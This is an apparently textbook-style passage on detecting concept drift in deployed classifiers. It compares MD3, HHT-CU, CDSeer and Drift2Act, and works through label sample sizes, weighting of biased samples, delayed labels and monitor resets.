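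MD3 responds to falls in margin density as well as rises. In one synthetic test, the error rate rose by 41 points while the support vector machine's margin density fell by 72 points. An operator without labels might mistake such a fall for an improvement and ignore it, but one who has labels has less reason to filter alarms by direction.

MD3 is less sensitive than a monitor of average uncertainty because it counts only inputs near the boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic compared the two on artificial data with 15 relevant features, using an ensemble of trees. Average uncertainty rose as soon as one relevant feature changed, MD3's margin density after six had changed, and the error rate after seven. MD3's lower sensitivity avoided false alarms, but it depended on an ensemble that could tolerate changes in a few features. MD3 raised no alarm on a stream of phishing websites when the classifier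 was a logistic regression trained to use as few features as possible.

### False alarms and label use

Sethi and Kantardzic first tested MD3 on six datasets in which they exchanged feature values halfway through. In one version they changed the most informative features, which harmed the classifier, and in the other the least informative, which did not. They compared MD3 with a support vector machine to an input-based detector that uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both detectors found every harmful change, but over the two versions MD3 raised 1 false alarm and the input-based detector raised 18.

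They then used six existing streams. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of inputs labelled after the initial training. The last column is for a detector that monitors the true errors.

| Stream | Never retrained | MD3 | Input-based detector | Error monitor (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 87.3% (18.9%) | 80.7% (18.9%) | 90.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% (12.6%) | 92.6% (21.9%) | 92.8% |
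| Phishing | 86.9% | 91.7% (5.3%) | 92.8% (21.3%) | 92.9% |
| Network attacks | 79.6% | 89.4% (7.9%) | 87.2% (15.8%) | 90.1% |
| Electricity | 62.3% | 66.9% (13%) | 66.4% (26%) | 68.4% |
| Forest cover | 62.2% | 71.3% (24.2%) | 74.9% (33.6%) | 74.2% |

On the first four streams, 2 of MD3's 6 alarms were false, compared with 7 of 12 for the input-based detector. But MD3 used few labels on the phishing stream partly because it retrained only once, while the other two detectors retrained twice and reached higher accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic also did not compare MD3 with retraining at even intervals, the baseline that did well in the earlier experiments.

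Confirmation keeps MD3 from replacing a good classifier with one trained on a small recent sample. It does not reduce the number of labels needed per alarm, because MD3 uses all N labels to check for drift. To save labels as well, an operator could label a small sample first and the rest of the training data only after confirming the drift.

### How many labels a confirmation takes

Suppose the error rate used to be p₀, and the operator wants to detect a rise to p₁. For a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false confirmation and an 80 percent chance of confirming a real rise, the number of randomly chosen labels is about

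n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Confirming a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 percent requires (0.793/0.05)², or about 250 labels. The operator would confirm the drift if roughly 33 or more of those predictions were wrong.

| Rise in error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 percent | about 1,470 |
| 10 to 15 percent | about 250 |
| 10 to 17.5 percent | about 120 |
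| 10 to 20 percent | about 70 |

These figures hold only if the operator knows the old error rate exactly. If that rate comes from a labelled sample of the same size as the new one, distinguishing a 15 percent error rate from a 10 percent one takes about 540 labels in each sample. The formula also requires independent inputs, so spreading the labels over a longer period after the alarm is better than labelling 250 similar inputs in a row.

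### Why the most uncertain inputs are a biased sample

Labeling only the most uncertain inputs gives a misleading error rate, even though those inputs are often the most useful for retraining. On the stable 80/20 stream, the classifier errs on 10 percent of all inputs but on 30 percent of the hard ones. An operator who labeled only hard inputs would wrongly conclude that the error rate had tripled. Comparing them with hard inputs from before the alarm would avoid that mistake but would miss any new errors among confident predictions.

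The operator can correct the bias by weighting each label by one over the probability of choosing that input. Suppose that, out of 800 easy and 200 hard inputs, the operator labels 80 easy and 100 hard ones at random. These contain about 4 and 30 errors, so the raw error rate is 34/180, or 19 percent. Each easy label represents 10 inputs and each hard label 2, which gives the correct estimate:

(4 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 1,000 = 10 percent

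The weights work only if every input has some chance of selection, and they make the estimate unstable if that chance is very small. If the operator labels just 8 of the 800 easy inputs, each one represents 100, and one error among them adds 10 percentage points to the estimate.

Moderately favoring uncertain inputs can reduce the number of labels needed. In this example, the best mix is about one third hard inputs instead of one fifth, and it needs about 20 percent fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision.

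### Testing the data before and after an alarm

Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018) propose a different confirmation test in *Request-and-Reverify*. One version of their detector, HHT-CU, monitors a score that, for two classes, is proportional to one minus confidence. When the average score rises, HHT-CU raises an alarm and requests labels for N inputs from before the alarm and N from after it, where N is the number of inputs used to train the first classifier.

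The test trains a new classifier on the older half of the labelled inputs and measures its errors on the newer half, then swaps the halves and repeats. It does the same after shuffling the inputs. If shuffling clearly changes the errors, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. The test therefore checks for drift itself, rather than for a loss of accuracy in the deployed classifier, as MD3 does.

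A second version, HHT-AG, applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each feature, then uses labels to check whether the joint distribution of a feature and the label has changed. Yu and colleagues also ran the alarm stage alone, so results with and without confirmation can be compared. Over seven synthetic streams, confirmation raised average precision (the share of alarms that were correct) only from 0.19 to 0.25, and average recall (the share of drifts detected) from 0.44 to 0.49. On two streams, confirmation exactly doubled the number of labels used.

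HHT-CU did much better than MD3 on the four two-class streams. Its precision and recall were between 0.52 and 0.92, and it used 26 to 29 percent of the labels. MD3's precision was at most 0.05 and its recall at most 0.16, far worse than in the tests by Sethi and Kantardzic. Yu and colleagues used a less sensitive alarm threshold of three standard deviations instead of two. Some of their streams also had only two features, while MD3 works best when many features carry similar information.

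### Missed drifts and steady sampling

Confirmation can reject a false alarm, but it never starts if there is no alarm. The chance of detecting a drift is therefore

P(detected) = P(alarm) × P(confirmed, given an alarm)

If the monitor raises an alarm for 70 percent of harmful drifts and the label test confirms 80 percent of those alarms, the system detects 56 percent of harmful drifts. Improving the label test can raise that to 70 percent at most. If the test wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms, the system retrains unnecessarily once for every 20 false alarms on average.

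Labels requested only after an alarm can't help when a detector misses the drift, as one of the synthetic streams used by Yu and colleagues shows. The labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not, and neither of their detectors raised an alarm. Both therefore used no labels, which could be mistaken for perfect efficiency by anyone who did not know about the drift. DDM, which monitored the true errors, scored 0.94 for both precision and recall.

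An operator can cover this gap by continuously labeling a small random sample. In the earlier mail filter example, where the error rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, about 50 random labels would be enough by the formula above. At ten labels a day, collecting them takes five days after the change, or somewhat longer if the operator allows for repeated tests.

CDSeer, the detector by Pham and colleagues, also requests labels steadily instead of waiting for an alarm. It clusters the latest 1,000 inputs by similarity and asks experts to label one input from each cluster, which amounts to at most 1 percent of the stream. The experts can label a different input from the same cluster if that is easier. CDSeer spreads the latest 15 labels to similar inputs and retrains its inspector model on these labeled inputs. It uses the Page-Hinkley test to monitor the inspector's disagreement with the deployed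 classifier.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on three streams whose inputs do not drift: ROUTER, which contains network data from Ericsson, and the synthetic streams SEA and Sine. They compared CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier detector that requests labels according to the classifier's confidence, and with Page-Hinkley applied to the true errors.

| Stream | Detector | Precision | Recall | Labels used |
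|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUTER | CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| ROUTER | ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| ROUTER | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 61.5% | 80% | 0.6% |
| SEA | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine | CDSeer | 48.1% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Sine | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |

CDSeer found most of the drifts with very few labels, but up to half of its alarms were false. Pham and colleagues report precision above 58.9 percent and recall above 90 percent on these streams, but those figures roughly match the results from the best settings for each stream, not the default settings in the table. Each stream also contains only two drifts. Choosing labels by confidence can miss drifts. On Sine, few predictions were uncertain enough to qualify for labeling, so ECHO requested almost no labels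 and missed half of the drifts.

CDSeer needs so few labels because it assumes that similar inputs have the same label. If newsletters form their own cluster, one label can show that the company now counts them all as spam. If the company counts only half of them as spam, for a reason the clusters do not reflect, that label will be wrong for the other half. Random sampling needs more labels but does not rely on this assumption.

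### Choosing a response under a budget

A confirmed rise in errors can be handled in ways other than retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, which chooses among seven actions: do nothing, recalibrate, adapt to unlabelled inputs, request labels, retrain, return to an earlier model, or hand inputs over to a person. Each has a cost, from 0.05 for one label to 12 for retraining.

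The controller estimates the probable type of drift from several signals, including entropy. It also labels a random sample from the latest 1,024 inputs and computes an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is below the 20 percent target, the controller chooses among the actions that need few resources. Otherwise, it hands inputs over and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. This reverses MD3's burden of proof, because the classifier keeps working only while labels show that it is accurate enough.

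This is expensive in labels. For n labels and a 5 percent risk of failure, the bound adds this margin to the sample's error rate:

√( ln(π²n² / 0.3) / (2n) )

The controller samples at most 64 labels at a step, which gives a margin of 0.30. Even if the sample contained no errors, the bound would be 30 percent, so a controller that followed the published settings would never let the classifier predict. If 10 percent of the sample were errors, the formula would require about 850 labels to bring the bound below 20 percent, before any allowance for repeating the test over time.

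The reported results are also hard to reconcile with the method. On tissue slides from several hospitals, Lamaakal and colleagues report that the error rate exceeded the target in 0 time steps with their controller, 7 with the same controller without the bound, and 9 with scheduled retraining. But they also report that the error rate took 62 steps to fall back below the target after a drift, so by their definitions it exceeded the target for at least 62 steps. The budget of 3,000 labels would cost 150 at their price, but they report a total cost of 24.6, so either the controller used far fewer labels or the total leaves most of them out. The results are therefore weak evidence that the controller saves money or prevents errors.

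Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is valid only when the inputs to be labeled are chosen at random. They suggest that an operator who wants to use most of the labeling budget on particular inputs reserve a small part for random checks.

### When labels arrive late

An alarm cannot be confirmed before the labels arrive. If an inspector can judge a part within an hour, 250 labels may take a day or two. In card fraud detection, most genuine payments get their label only after about a month, so an alarm today may have no reliable confirmation until next month.

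The operator should choose the sample when the inputs arrive and wait for all of its labels. Fraud labels arrive sooner, so using whichever labels come first would give fraud too much weight. The steady random sample has the same delay, so if the monitor misses a drift, the sample will detect it about a month late.

Labels for inputs that arrived before the alarm may be available sooner, but some of those inputs may date from before the drift. MD3 avoids this by labelling only the inputs that follow the alarm, which adds N inputs to the detection delay. In the worked example, this increases the delay from 110 inputs to about 610. While waiting for confirmation, the operator can send the least certain predictions to a person or return to an earlier model, if one works on the new data.

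### Resetting the monitor

Like ADWIN, MD3 needs a reset after retraining. It computes new reference values for accuracy and margin density from the labels used for retraining, but its published algorithm does not reset the running average. In the worked example, that average has reached about 0.41 by the time of retraining. If the new classifier's normal margin density is 0.20, the average will stay above the alarm threshold for more than 600 inputs, and MD3 will request another 500 labels immediately. Resetting the average to the new reference margin density prevents this.

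Recalibration also changes the signal. With a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.85 becomes 0.70, which moves the input into the margin. The operator should therefore calibrate the new classifier before measuring the reference level, using held-out labels for both. With 100 labels, an error rate of 10 percent has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the new reference will be imprecise until the steady sample adds more labels.

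A rejected alarm also requires a reset. If new cameras make the images darker without causing errors, uncertainty will stay high and the monitor will keep requesting labels. For this reason, HHT-CU restarts its alarm stage after a rejection. The operator should accept the new level of uncertainty as normal but keep the original error rate as the standard for confirmation. If the operator instead resets that standard each time the error rate rises, from 10 to 13, 16 and then 19 percent, a test that tolerates rises of 4 points will never confirm a drift.
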